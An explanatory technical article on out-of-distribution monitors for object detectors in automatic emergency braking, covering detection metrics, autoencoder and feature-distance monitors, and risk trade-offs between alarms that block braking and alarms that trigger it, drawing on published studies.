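# Out-of-distribution monitors for object detectors in automatic emergency braking

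## How emergency braking detects obstacles and what a monitor adds

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a driver-assistance function that applies a car's brakes by itself, but only when a collision is seconds away. The driver remains in charge of the car. If the system relies on a camera, the images are processed by an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class, such as pedestrian or vehicle, and a confidence score.

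The neural network that detects obstacles learns from example images, and its behaviour on images unlike them is hard to predict. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor is a second component meant to catch those cases. It scores how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. However, the detector may still handle an unfamiliar image correctly, and an alarm can improve safety only once someone has decided how the brakes should respond to it.

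### One braking decision

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, set out each step of a braking decision in SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that they built for a driving simulator. A radar reports an object ahead of the car, with its position and relative speed. A small program then computes the time to collision (TTC), which is the distance d to the object divided by the closing speed v:

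TTC = d / v

The TTC formula assumes that the car and the object both keep their present speed and direction. The program passes the latest camera image to the object detector only when the TTC drops below four seconds. If the detector reports that the object is a pedestrian, the OOD monitor scores the detection, and a set of hand-written rules rejects physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The program sends the brake command only if the detection passes both checks, and in SMIRK that command is always for full braking force. Because SMIRK's monitor runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, it can reject a detection but cannot identify a pedestrian the detector missed.

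A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) toward a pedestrian standing 60 m ahead has a TTC of 4 s. Its braking distance is v²/(2a), where a is the deceleration. At 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, this is 225/16, or about 14 m. The system therefore has about 46 m, or three seconds, to decide before it must brake to stop short of the pedestrian. The latest TTC at which braking can still prevent the collision is the braking distance divided by the speed, v/(2a), which is 0.94 s here. This value increases with speed, and it doubles on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s².

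Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, studied a system with a camera and no radar, and gave it 250 ms for each image, or four images a second. About twelve images of the pedestrian arrive before it is too late to stop. The car travels 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 m in each 250 ms, so losing one image hardly matters when the car has 46 m left before it must brake.

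If someone steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, the car cannot stop in time, but braking immediately at 8 m/s² would cut the impact speed to √(15² − 2·8·10), about 8 m/s. If braking starts 250 ms later, the car has only 6.25 m in which to slow down and hits the pedestrian at about 11 m/s, with nearly twice the kinetic energy. A monitor that needs computing time, or that waits for a second image to confirm the first, can cause such a delay. Detections in twelve successive images are also not independent, because rain that hides a pedestrian in one image will probably hide her in the next. Yuhas and Easwaran leave this dependence out of their calculations and list it among their limitations.

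### What the detector puts out and how engineers score it

Both systems use versions of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of detectors fast enough for live video. YOLO divides the image into a grid of cells. Each cell predicts boxes that may contain an object, with a confidence score for each box and a class for its content. Several boxes often cover the same person, so a step called non-max suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. This step's running time depends on the number of boxes, so the time to a decision varies with the image, which is awkward for a system with a deadline. A confidence threshold determines which boxes count as detections.

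Engineers fix a detector's list of classes before training. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) explains that everything else is background, which the detector should ignore. A detector of pedestrians and vehicles is therefore correct to output no box for a mattress on the road.

To score a box, engineers compare it with a reference box that marks the object's true position. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. With P for the predicted and T for the true box:

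IoU = area(P ∩ T) / area(P ∪ T)

The intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they do not touch. The common threshold for a match is 0.5, which is stricter than it sounds, because two boxes of equal size score exactly 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the standard definitions. A predicted box that reaches the threshold with an object is a true positive, unless it duplicates an earlier match. Duplicates and boxes that match no object are false positives, and an object without a matching box is a false negative.

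An ordinary yes-or-no test has a fourth count, the true negative, but it has no sensible value for boxes. A true negative would be a place with no object where the detector drew no box, and every image contains an enormous number of those. SMIRK's camera images are 752 × 480 pixels, which allows about 33 billion different boxes along the pixel boundaries. If the edges may fall anywhere, the number is infinite, which is the reason *Dynamic Object Comprehension* (2022) gives for leaving out true negatives. Without true negatives, engineers can't calculate a false positive rate, which divides the false positives by all the negatives, so they count false positives per image instead. They also use precision (the share of boxes that are right) and recall (the share of objects that the detector found), neither of which needs true negatives. Average precision, the main figure in most detector comparisons,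 is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold changes.

None of these numbers directly measures whether the car brakes correctly. Borg and colleagues show two boxes that are on real pedestrians but fall below the IoU threshold of 0.5. One, with an IoU of 0.3, is much smaller than its reference box, which is itself doubtful because a single pixel below the person's arm probably stretches it. The other, with an IoU of 0.4, is much too large. Both count as false positives, yet braking would be right if either person were on a collision course. Under the standard counts, each picture would contain two errors, because the pedestrian without an adequate match also counts as a false negative. SMIRK's rules record a false negative only where there is no box at all. Borg and colleagues report that their team needed a lot of time to agree on what these terms meant,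 and they recommend internal training for anyone who attempts the same.

Yuhas and Easwaran avoid the difficulty by scoring whole images. They count a false positive when the detector reports a pedestrian or vehicle in an image that has none, and a false negative when it draws no box in an image that has at least one. True negatives can then be counted as images with no such object and no box, and the results correspond directly to the decision whether to brake. The test is lenient, because an image passes if the detector boxes a parked car but misses the child beside it. The scoring also doesn't consider position, so every visible vehicle counts as a reason to stop.

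### Unfamiliar scenes, unfamiliar objects and ordinary mistakes

An image is out of distribution only relative to a particular training set. A foggy street is unfamiliar to a detector trained on sunny days, but not to one trained on fog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes being out of distribution from being outside the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic a system is designed for. For a traffic-sign detector built for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, but the network may not have learned to recognize that sign. A car's detector can therefore receive unfamiliar images even when the car is driving within its ODD.

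The first of three cases to separate for braking is an unfamiliar scene, in which familiar things appear under new conditions, such as fog, or night for a detector trained on daytime images. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of images, p(x), changes while the probability of a label given an image, p(y|x), stays the same. The correct label for a pedestrian in fog is still "pedestrian", and the detector may well give it.

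An unfamiliar object is one outside the detector's class list, a case called semantic shift. *Detecting What Matters* (2025), a paper on detection for autonomous vehicles, uses "out of distribution" in this sense. Any label the detector gives such an object is wrong, but that can be harmless for braking, since the car also stops for a deer labeled "pedestrian". It is dangerous if the detector misses the deer and draws no box around it.

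A detector can also miss a familiar object, such as a pedestrian in daylight and ordinary clothes. Hodge and colleagues attribute such gaps to the model's structure or training rather than to missing data, and their broad definition counts them as out of distribution for that model. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats finding them as a separate task, misclassification detection, which assumes that the inputs come from the training distribution. The narrower usage, in which "out of distribution" (OOD) means unlike the training data, fits the monitors better. Under that definition, a perfect OOD monitor would raise no alarm for this pedestrian, because the image resembles the training data.

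A detector can therefore be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show a related problem with image classifiers, which give a whole image one label. Their paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, shows that a classifier's internal features for an unfamiliar image can resemble those for familiar images. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A monitor that measured distance in the classifier's internal features scored 0.537, because nothing in the training required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat.

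Monitors that used the classifier's own uncertainty failed on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The classifier was uncertain about familiar photographs that contained several labelled things, and the monitors barely separated these from unfamiliar images (AUROC around 0.6). The classifier labelled images of striped textures, which belonged to no class, about as confidently as familiar images, and the monitors did no better than chance at separating the two.

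A street-scene detector may behave differently from these classifiers, so the figures should not be applied to cars. But the underlying argument still applies that uncertainty about which known class an object belongs to is different from distance from the training data. Li and colleagues add that designers build networks to give the same answers when noise or lighting changes. The better they succeed, the more often an alarm about an unfamiliar scene will concern an image that the detector handles correctly. Training a network to detect unfamiliar inputs can also make it less accurate. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be uncertain on a set of outlier images, its accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions fell by more than 10%.

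The design of a test can hide all this. Yuhas and Easwaran trained their detector on images with no rain or 10% rain, and they set the OOD boundary at 10% because the detector's performance begins to degrade there. In their data, the detector therefore tends to do worse on unfamiliar images. This is the most favourable situation for a monitor, but it is not guaranteed to hold on public roads.

### The autoencoder as a monitor

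Hodge and colleagues sort monitors into filters, which use features of the detector's own network, and wrappers, which run a second model around it. A filter needs little extra computing, but its performance depends closely on the network it checks. A wrapper gives an independent score but needs more processor time, and in a car it may have to share one small graphics chip with the detector.

Of the separate monitors, an autoencoder is the simplest to explain. It consists of two networks in a row. The encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, 1,024 of them in SMIRK, a compression of about 97%. The decoder rebuilds the image from that list alone. Developers train the two together on familiar images, so as to make the mean squared error between the input x and the reconstruction x′ as small as possible:

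E = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here n is the number of pixel values. The list is too short to hold a copy of the image, so the pair can reproduce an image only by using regularities in the training images. An image that lacks those regularities should come out distorted, with a larger error. The monitor raises an alarm when E exceeds a threshold θ, which Borg and colleagues set at 0.004.

This formula does not include the detector's output, so a foggy image produces the same E whether the detector finds the pedestrian or misses him.

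Averaging the reconstruction error over all pixels also hides errors on small objects. An object of 30 × 30 pixels fills 0.25% of SMIRK's camera image, so even a very poor reconstruction of it barely changes the mean. When Borg and colleagues scored whole images, the error showed promise for detecting major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. It could not single out an unusual object on the road, so they scored the area around each detection instead.

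A closer fit to the familiar images does not necessarily make a better monitor. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional toy example in which familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar values one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar values exactly ranks −3 and +3 as equally suspicious, although −3 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A model centred much too far to the left fits the familiar data very badly, but it reaches about 0.92 because it ranks larger values as more suspicious. The useful quantity is the ratio of p(x | unfamiliar) to p(x | familiar), which nobody can compute without some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will be. A plain autoencoder doesn't compute a probability, but it has the same limitation because it is trained only on familiar images.

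At any threshold θ, a monitor can raise a false alarm on a familiar input or miss an unfamiliar one. Lowering θ reduces missed alarms but increases false ones, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better score reduces both. Li and colleagues tested monitors that use a classifier's uncertainty on 14 networks. With each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the monitors also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

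If the monitor scores every image, at four images a second, wrongly flagging the remaining 5% of familiar images produces a false alarm every five seconds on average. A monitor has far fewer chances to raise a false alarm if it scores only objects that the radar shows to be on a collision course and the detector has classified as pedestrians.

### Missed obstacles and false braking

All these errors matter because they can lead to two hazards, missed obstacles and false braking. When the system misses an obstacle, the car does not brake for a real obstacle on a collision course. In false braking, which many authors call ghost or phantom braking, the car brakes hard for no reason, and a vehicle behind may run into it. Yuhas and Easwaran base their analysis on the same pair, which they describe as inaction in the presence of a hazard and action in its absence.

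In a workshop, Borg and colleagues rated the severity and controllability of both hazards. They judged a missed pedestrian very severe, with a high risk of death, but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They judged false braking less severe, though possibly fatal, and hardly controllable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. The rating for missed pedestrians assumes an attentive driver. In the example at 15 m/s, a driver who waits for the system to act and notices its failure only at a TTC of 0.94 s can no longer stop in time.

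Whether a car has braked for "no reason" depends on the system's specification. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so Borg and colleagues class braking for a traffic cone or an animal as ghost braking, even when the object is in the car's path. This classification relies on their assumption that the car also has systems for other hazards, such as large animals. In a car without those systems, failing to brake for the animal would count as missing an obstacle.

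A single error by the detector or the monitor does not necessarily cause a missed obstacle or false braking. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image at 60 m, it still has about eleven more images in which to detect her. The hazard that a monitor's error can cause depends on how engineers connect the alarm to the brakes. A false alarm about a real pedestrian can cause a missed obstacle if alarms block braking, and a false alarm on an empty road can cause false braking if alarms trigger it.

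## Risk analysis of what an alarm should do to the brakes

Hodge and colleagues say that developers deploying a model need a strategy that specifies what to do immediately after an alarm and how to assess and correct its cause.

An alarm can affect emergency braking in three main ways. A blocking alarm stops the car from braking in response to the detector's finding, as in SMIRK. With a braking alarm, which Yuhas and Easwaran analyse, the car brakes if either the detector reports an obstacle or the monitor raises an alarm. An alarm can also put the car into a degraded mode, in which it warns the driver, slows down gently or relies on its radar until the alarms stop.

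A blocking alarm can only prevent braking, so it reduces false braking but leads to more missed obstacles, while a braking alarm can only add braking and has the opposite effects. The choice between them depends on how much of one hazard a designer should accept to reduce the other.

### Deriving the probability of each hazard

Yuhas and Easwaran compare designs by their risk, which is the sum over all hazards of probability times severity:

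R = Σ P(Eᵢ) · S(Eᵢ)

They treat the risk of a correct decision as negligible, which leaves only missed obstacles and false braking. Let q be the share of braking decisions that involve a real obstacle on a collision course. M is the share of those obstacles for which the car does not brake, and F is the share of clear cases in which it does. With severities S_M and S_F, the risk per decision is:

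R = q · M · S_M + (1 − q) · F · S_F

M and F depend on how often the monitor raises an alarm in each of four situations. The values below are illustrative and do not describe a real system.

| Situation | How often it occurs | Share the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, detector reports it | 1 − m = 98% of obstacles | h = 1% |
| Obstacle, detector misses it | m = 2% of obstacles | u = 60% |
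| Clear, detector reports an obstacle | f = 0.5% of clear cases | g = 90% |
| Clear, detector reports nothing | 1 − f = 99.5% of clear cases | c = 1% |

Without a monitor, M = m and F = f. A blocking alarm matters only when the detector has reported something. It removes the false reports that the monitor flags, but it also removes the correct detections that the monitor flags:

M = m + (1 − m)h = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.98%

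F = f(1 − g) = 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.05%

A braking alarm matters only when the detector has reported nothing. It rescues the flagged misses and adds braking in the flagged clear cases:

M = m(1 − u) = 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%

F = f + (1 − f)c = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5%

Yuhas and Easwaran derive their version from a fault tree that also includes missed computing deadlines.

### When the detector is better off alone

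Suppose that 1% of decisions involve a real obstacle. Out of 100,000 decisions, 1,000 then have an obstacle and 99,000 are clear.

| Arrangement | Missed obstacles | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 20 | 495 |
| Blocking alarm | about 30 | about 50 |
| Braking alarm | 8 | about 1,480 |

The blocking alarm prevents 445.5 cases of false braking but causes 9.8 more missed obstacles, so it lowers the risk only if a miss is less than 445.5/9.8, or about 45 times, as severe as false braking. The braking alarm prevents 12 misses but causes 985 more cases of false braking, so it lowers the risk only if a miss is more than about 82 times as severe. Between 45 and 82, the detector alone has the lowest risk. For example, if one case of false braking counts as 1 and a miss counts as 60, the total risk is 1,695 for the detector alone, 1,838 with a blocking alarm and 1,960 with a braking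 alarm.

A monitor that flags 60% of misses and only 1% of correct decisions can make things worse, because correct decisions are so much more common. On clear roads, the monitor flags 445.5 false reports but also 985 cases in which the detector was rightly silent.

If a more selective monitor flagged only 0.5% of correct decisions, with everything else unchanged, a blocking alarm would lower the risk at any ratio below about 91 and a braking alarm at any ratio above about 41. At every ratio, at least one of them would improve on the plain detector.

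### How the share of real obstacles moves the band

In general, a blocking alarm lowers the risk if

S_M / S_F < [(1 − q)/q] · fg / [(1 − m)h]

and a braking alarm lowers it if

S_M / S_F > [(1 − q)/q] · (1 − f)c / (mu)

Both limits are proportional to (1 − q)/q, the number of clear cases per real obstacle, so both rise as obstacles become rarer. The upper limit stays about 1.8 times the lower one.

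| Share of decisions with a real obstacle | Blocking lowers risk below | Braking lowers risk above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| 1% | 45 | 82 |
| 0.1% | 459 | 828 |

Yuhas and Easwaran give a missed obstacle a severity of 3, because it can lead to a head-on collision, and false braking a severity of 1. With these severities and the illustrative error rates, a braking alarm lowers the risk only if more than about 22% of decisions involve an obstacle, and a blocking alarm only if fewer than about 13% do. Their setup favours the braking alarm because obstacles are far more common in their images than emergencies are on a real road. Their scoring counts every visible vehicle and pedestrian, and their simulated town had extra ones.

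The share also depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose a car meets one imminent collision in 1,000 hours of driving, and its camera system processes four images a second. If each image counts as a decision and twelve show the obstacle, the share is 12 in 14.4 million. Braking on an alarm would then lower the risk only if a miss were about a million times as severe as false braking. The alarm would also brake the car unnecessarily about 143 times an hour.

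Nobody would build that system. A radar check like SMIRK's removes most clear cases before the monitor runs, which raises q. The remaining clear cases are unusual because the radar has reported something, so engineers have to measure the monitor's alarm rates again on those cases.

### Do the alarms coincide with the detector's errors?

The example assumes that the monitor flags misses sixty times as often as correct detections. Yuhas and Easwaran instead assume that the detector's and monitor's results are independent as long as both finish on time, and they justify this by training the monitor separately.

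If the monitor's alarms are independent of the detector's errors, it flags the same share of misses as of correct detections. In the example it flags 2.18% of all obstacles, so it would also flag 2.18% of the misses, and braking on an alarm would reduce missed obstacles from 2% to 1.96%. If the overall alarm rate on clear cases also stayed the same, a miss would have to be more than 3,000 times as severe as false braking to justify braking on an alarm. A monitor is therefore useful only if its alarms depend on whether the detector is wrong. Independent errors are desirable in two detectors that search for the same pedestrian, because they are then unlikely to both miss her.

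A real monitor's alarms can be almost independent of the detector's errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors on a YOLO detector that finds runways for landing aircraft. Their OOD monitor compared four properties of each image, such as brightness and the number of edges, with the training images. On 2,212 ordinary test images, the detector was wrong 20% of the time. Calculations from the published shares show that the monitor flagged about 20% of the images with errors and 19% of those without. In the heaviest simulated fog, it flagged about 96% of the images with errors and 94% of those without. A different monitor, which examined the detector's internal features, did better on the ordinary images, flagging about 20% of those with errors and 8% of those without.

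Pooling test images from different conditions can make a monitor that reacts to noise appear to detect errors. In the heaviest simulated noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images and the OOD monitor rejected every image. If these were pooled with an equal number of ordinary images, the monitor would appear to flag 84% of errors and only 34% of correct results. It would still be reacting to the noise, which also causes errors. The favourable rates would hold only on roads with the same mix of conditions.

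Training the detector and the monitor on the same images can reduce the share of misses that the monitor flags. If the images show many unlabelled people half hidden by parked cars, the detector learns to ignore such people, and an autoencoder trained on the same images learns to reproduce them well. The detector then misses them and the autoencoder raises no alarm. If such cases lowered the share of flagged misses in the example from 60% to 30%, the severity ratio needed for a braking alarm would double to about 164. That share is also hard to measure, because a test with 1,000 obstacles yields only about 20 misses, of which 60% is 12.

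Even a good measurement may no longer hold after the next software update. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested a simulated self-driving car at five stages of its training. The monitor stayed the same throughout and used lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, to trigger emergency braking. It was not an OOD monitor, but the problem they looked for could affect one too. Each version of the car drove 2,400 scenarios with and without the monitor.

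Between the second and fifth stages, in default traffic, the car's crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. But the monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes, 57% instead of 76%, because the remaining situations were harder for it. The crash rate with the monitor therefore rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125. With twice as many vehicles, the later version crashed 26% less often on its own but 18% more often with the monitor. An engineer who assumed the monitor was as effective as before would have underestimated the later version's crash rate with the monitor by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels. Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate for real cars, since their car was still very unsafe.

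Retraining a detector on formerly unfamiliar images could have a similar effect. In the example, the detector misses 20 of every 1,000 obstacles, and 12 of those misses trigger an alarm. If retraining fixes ten of those 12 and none of the eight that don't trigger one, the detector's miss rate halves to 1%. A car that brakes on alarms still misses 0.8% of obstacles, as before. The monitor now prevents only two misses instead of 12, so the severity ratio needed to justify it rises from 82 to almost 500.

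### Errors in successive images

Yuhas and Easwaran also model successive images as independent, which affects any conversion of a rate per image into a rate per encounter.

If an alarm applies the brakes, the probability of false braking is about 1.5% per image of a clear road. For a car that brakes when any one of twelve such images triggers it, the probability rises to 16.5% if the errors are independent, but stays at 1.5% if the same shadow causes the same error in all twelve.

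Assuming that errors are independent between images understates the risk of missing an obstacle. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians independently in each image, it will almost never miss the same pedestrian in twelve consecutive images. But if the misses occur because fog hides a pedestrian throughout the approach, the probability of missing all twelve times is still 2%.

A designer might require two alarms in a row before braking. This would cut false braking to about 0.02% if false alarms were independent, but it would not help with the shadow. *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* (Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues, 2022) discusses such repetition over time, along with monitoring, as a way to reduce error rates. Its railway and automotive examples show that machine learning is still far from the error rates that safety objectives require.

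### Whether any response counts as safe

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that a monitor that warned about every input would make the monitored network safe, although the network would perform badly. This holds only if the system can do something safe after a warning. If every image raised an alarm, an alarm that blocks braking would switch off emergency braking altogether, and one that triggers braking would stop the car in traffic. The model of Yuhas and Easwaran has no neutral option either, because keeping the car's speed while waiting for another image is also an action with its own risk.

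*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for comparing such consequences. Safety Gain is the hazard the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains, and Availability Cost is the loss in the system's ability to do its job. The first two add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same measures to a monitor for driving and counts unnecessary interventions as lost availability. This understates the harm in emergency braking, where an unnecessary intervention can injure someone. Safety Gain can include this harm because it can be negative, as it is for both responses in the worked example when the severity ratio is between 45 and 82.

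In one experiment, Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that must find an emergency landing site. The monitor's Safety Gain was 0.805 when they scored it on each candidate site separately, but only 0.108 when they scored the site the drone finally chose. The monitor sometimes rejected good sites, and there wasn't always another safe one.

They found a similar gap for a car in the CARLA driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and a YOLO detector had to trigger the brakes. The monitor checked for low image contrast and for bounding boxes that appeared implausibly from one image to the next, and any alarm stopped the car. The team ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare.

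The monitor scored very well on individual images, with a Safety Gain of 0.187, a Residual Hazard of 0.060 and an Availability Cost of only 0.065. In the driving simulation, it prevented half of the accidents but reduced availability by 80%. The image-by-image score counts a false alarm as one lost image, but the simulated car did not start again after stopping, so one early alarm made it unavailable for the rest of the run. This overstates the loss of availability for a car that could drive on. The safety result is also based on few cases, because only 15% of the runs, or about eight, would have ended in an accident without the monitor.

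The runway tests by Dario and colleagues show a similar trade-off, though without a simulated vehicle. Their three monitors together caught about half of the detector's errors but also rejected correct results on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### The case for each response

The best argument for letting an alarm block automatic braking is that a driver can still brake when the system fails to, but can hardly counteract false braking. SMIRK's developers made the same judgment when they rated the two hazards. Terrosi and colleagues note that some autonomous vehicles were frequently hit from behind after braking hard in road tests.

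Whether a blocking alarm or a braking alarm is better can depend on how often the driver brakes in time after a miss. Suppose a miss that nobody corrects is 100 times as severe as false braking. If the driver brakes in time in 60% of misses, the effective severity ratio falls to 40, and a blocking alarm lowers the risk in the worked example. If the driver never brakes in time, the ratio stays at 100 and a braking alarm is better.

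A figure like 60% may be too generous. Emergency braking is needed mostly when the driver has not reacted, so an average driver's reactions are a poor guide. Fog that causes an alarm also makes it harder for the driver to see the pedestrian. An alarm that blocks braking also cannot save a pedestrian whom the detector missed.

The only reason to let an alarm apply the brakes is that doing so can prevent an accident. Braking makes most sense where a large share of the decisions involve real obstacles, where nobody else is likely to brake, and where a sudden stop does little harm, as at low speed with no one close behind. On a motorway, a full emergency stop triggered by an unfamiliar cloud of spray could cause an accident.

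Degrading avoids the choice between full braking and none, so it can reduce both the probability and severity of a wrong alarm. One way is to brake on an alarm only if the radar also reports an object in the car's path. Suppose the radar does so for 95% of the flagged misses and 10% of the flagged clear cases. The rate of missed obstacles would then be 0.86% and the rate of false braking 0.6%, and the severity ratio needed to justify braking would fall from 82 to about 9. This gain disappears if the system already uses the same radar report to decide when to consult the camera.

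Slowing down gently can also help. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s cannot stop for someone who steps out 10 m ahead. If an earlier alarm has slowed it to 12 m/s, it needs 144/16 = 9 m and just stops in time if it brakes at once. But the alarm has to come before the pedestrian steps out. That is plausible for fog or heavy rain, which last for minutes, and much less so for an unfamiliar object that appears at the last moment.

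A warning has the same limitation, because the driver needs time to react. It also has to be rare enough for the driver to take it seriously. At four images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of images would produce a false warning every 25 seconds on average.

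## Tests on stored images of unfamiliar inputs and detector errors

Whether an alarm should affect the brakes depends on how often alarms coincide with the detector's errors. The cheapest way to measure this is to run the detector and the monitor on stored images that people have already labelled, and count how many alarms coincide with errors. Most researchers who use stored images test whether the monitor picks out unfamiliar objects. A few test whether it picks out the detector's errors, which matters more for braking.

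### Scores from the detector's output

The simplest monitors use numbers that the detector computes anyway. For each box, the network produces a raw score s_k for every class k, and many detectors then apply the softmax function, which turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j)

A confidence monitor raises an alarm when the largest of these probabilities is low. An entropy monitor uses all of them:

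H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. An energy monitor goes back to the raw scores:

Energy = −log Σ exp(s_k)

The energy is low when at least one raw score is high, so the monitor raises an alarm when the energy exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a detector with two classes gives one box a raw score of 6 for "pedestrian" and 2 for "vehicle", and gives another box 1 and −3. The gap is 4 in both cases, so both boxes have a pedestrian probability of 0.98 and an entropy of 0.09. Their energies are −6.0 and −1.0. Only the energy monitor can rank the second box as more suspicious, because softmax discards the overall level of the scores. None of the three monitors would flag a deer that gets a very high raw score for "pedestrian".

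### Distances in the internal features

Before it computes class scores, the network describes the contents of each box with a long list of numbers, its features. A distance monitor compares this list, z, with the features of familiar objects. Developers first compute the mean features μ_c of the training boxes in each class c. They also compute a covariance matrix V, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is then:

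d(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix V⁻¹ gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that varies little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first feature and 0.25 in the second.

The Mahalanobis formula assumes that each class forms a single cloud of points and that all the clouds have the same shape. A nearest-neighbour monitor avoids this assumption by storing the features of many training boxes and measuring the distance from a new box to the k-th closest of them. It needs more memory and a search for every new box.

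A monitor's accuracy depends heavily on which layer it uses. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, measured Mahalanobis distances in several layers of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. On driving images, the AUROC was 0.944 in the last layer of the general image network and 0.878 in the last layer before the output. In their view, the later layers serve only to separate the known classes, so they need not keep the features that distinguish an unknown object. Li and colleagues' classifier failed on dogs for the same reason.

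In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) could test only output scores on YOLOv8, because they found no features in that network that belong to a single predicted object. This limits the choice of monitors for emergency braking, where the fast YOLO detectors are common.

### Monitors trained on each detected object

Developers can train a small second network to judge each box instead of choosing a formula. *SAFE* (2022), short for "sensitivity-aware features", is the best-known example. It leaves the detector unchanged and, for every box the detector draws, collects features from the layers that react most strongly to unfamiliar inputs. The small network turns these features into a score for how unfamiliar the object is.

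Training such a network requires examples of unfamiliar objects, but nobody can collect all of them in advance. SAFE instead uses familiar images with small disturbances calculated to upset the detector. VOS, another method from 2022, generates artificial outliers and retrains the detector itself with them. Both methods assume that a network that learns to flag these substitutes will also flag a mattress or a deer.

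### How to read AUROC and FPR95

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, across every possible threshold. It therefore includes thresholds that no carmaker would use, such as one that flags half of all familiar inputs.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% detection, measures errors at a single threshold, but researchers define it in two ways. In its plain sense, the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, and FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that raise a false alarm. Lee and colleagues, like Montoya and colleagues, count familiar boxes as the positive class, so their threshold accepts 95% of familiar boxes, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar boxes that it also accepts. The false-alarm rate is then always 5%, and FPR95 measures missed alarms. Under this definition, an FPR95 of 24% means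 that the monitor misses 24% of unfamiliar boxes and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones, whereas under the first definition the two rates would be swapped.

### Results on driving images

Jens Henriksson, one of SMIRK's developers, spent several years testing monitors on increasingly difficult images and summarizes the work in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023). A 2019 study used two collections of tiny photographs, one as familiar inputs and the other as unfamiliar ones. A 2021 study found that a monitor's performance varies with how far the network has been trained when developers apply the monitor. Another 2021 study, on partly hidden pedestrians, found that adding parallel or specialized networks can improve the confidence of predictions.

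Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) then moved to full street scenes in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. They used three networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of images mostly from German cities. These networks assign every pixel to a class, such as road or person, instead of drawing boxes. For each pixel, the team computed a Mahalanobis distance from the network's output to the outputs for correctly labelled training pixels of the same class. Rejecting distant pixels should remove errors, but it also leaves part of the image without a label.

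The team set two example requirements. The risk, defined as 1 − IoU for the accepted pixels, had to be at most 15%, and the network had to label at least half of the pixels.

| Test images | AUC of the distance, three networks | Pixels still labelled at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation set | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe, validation set | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 0.61–0.69 | 0.01–43% |
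| BDD100K, United States | 0.61–0.73 | below 1% |

The distance worked best on the images most like the training data and worst on the images for which a car would need a monitor. On the American images, labeling half of the pixels meant accepting a risk of 28.6%, even with the best network. On several sets, one network's risk increased as the threshold became stricter, because the monitor was removing correctly labeled pixels.

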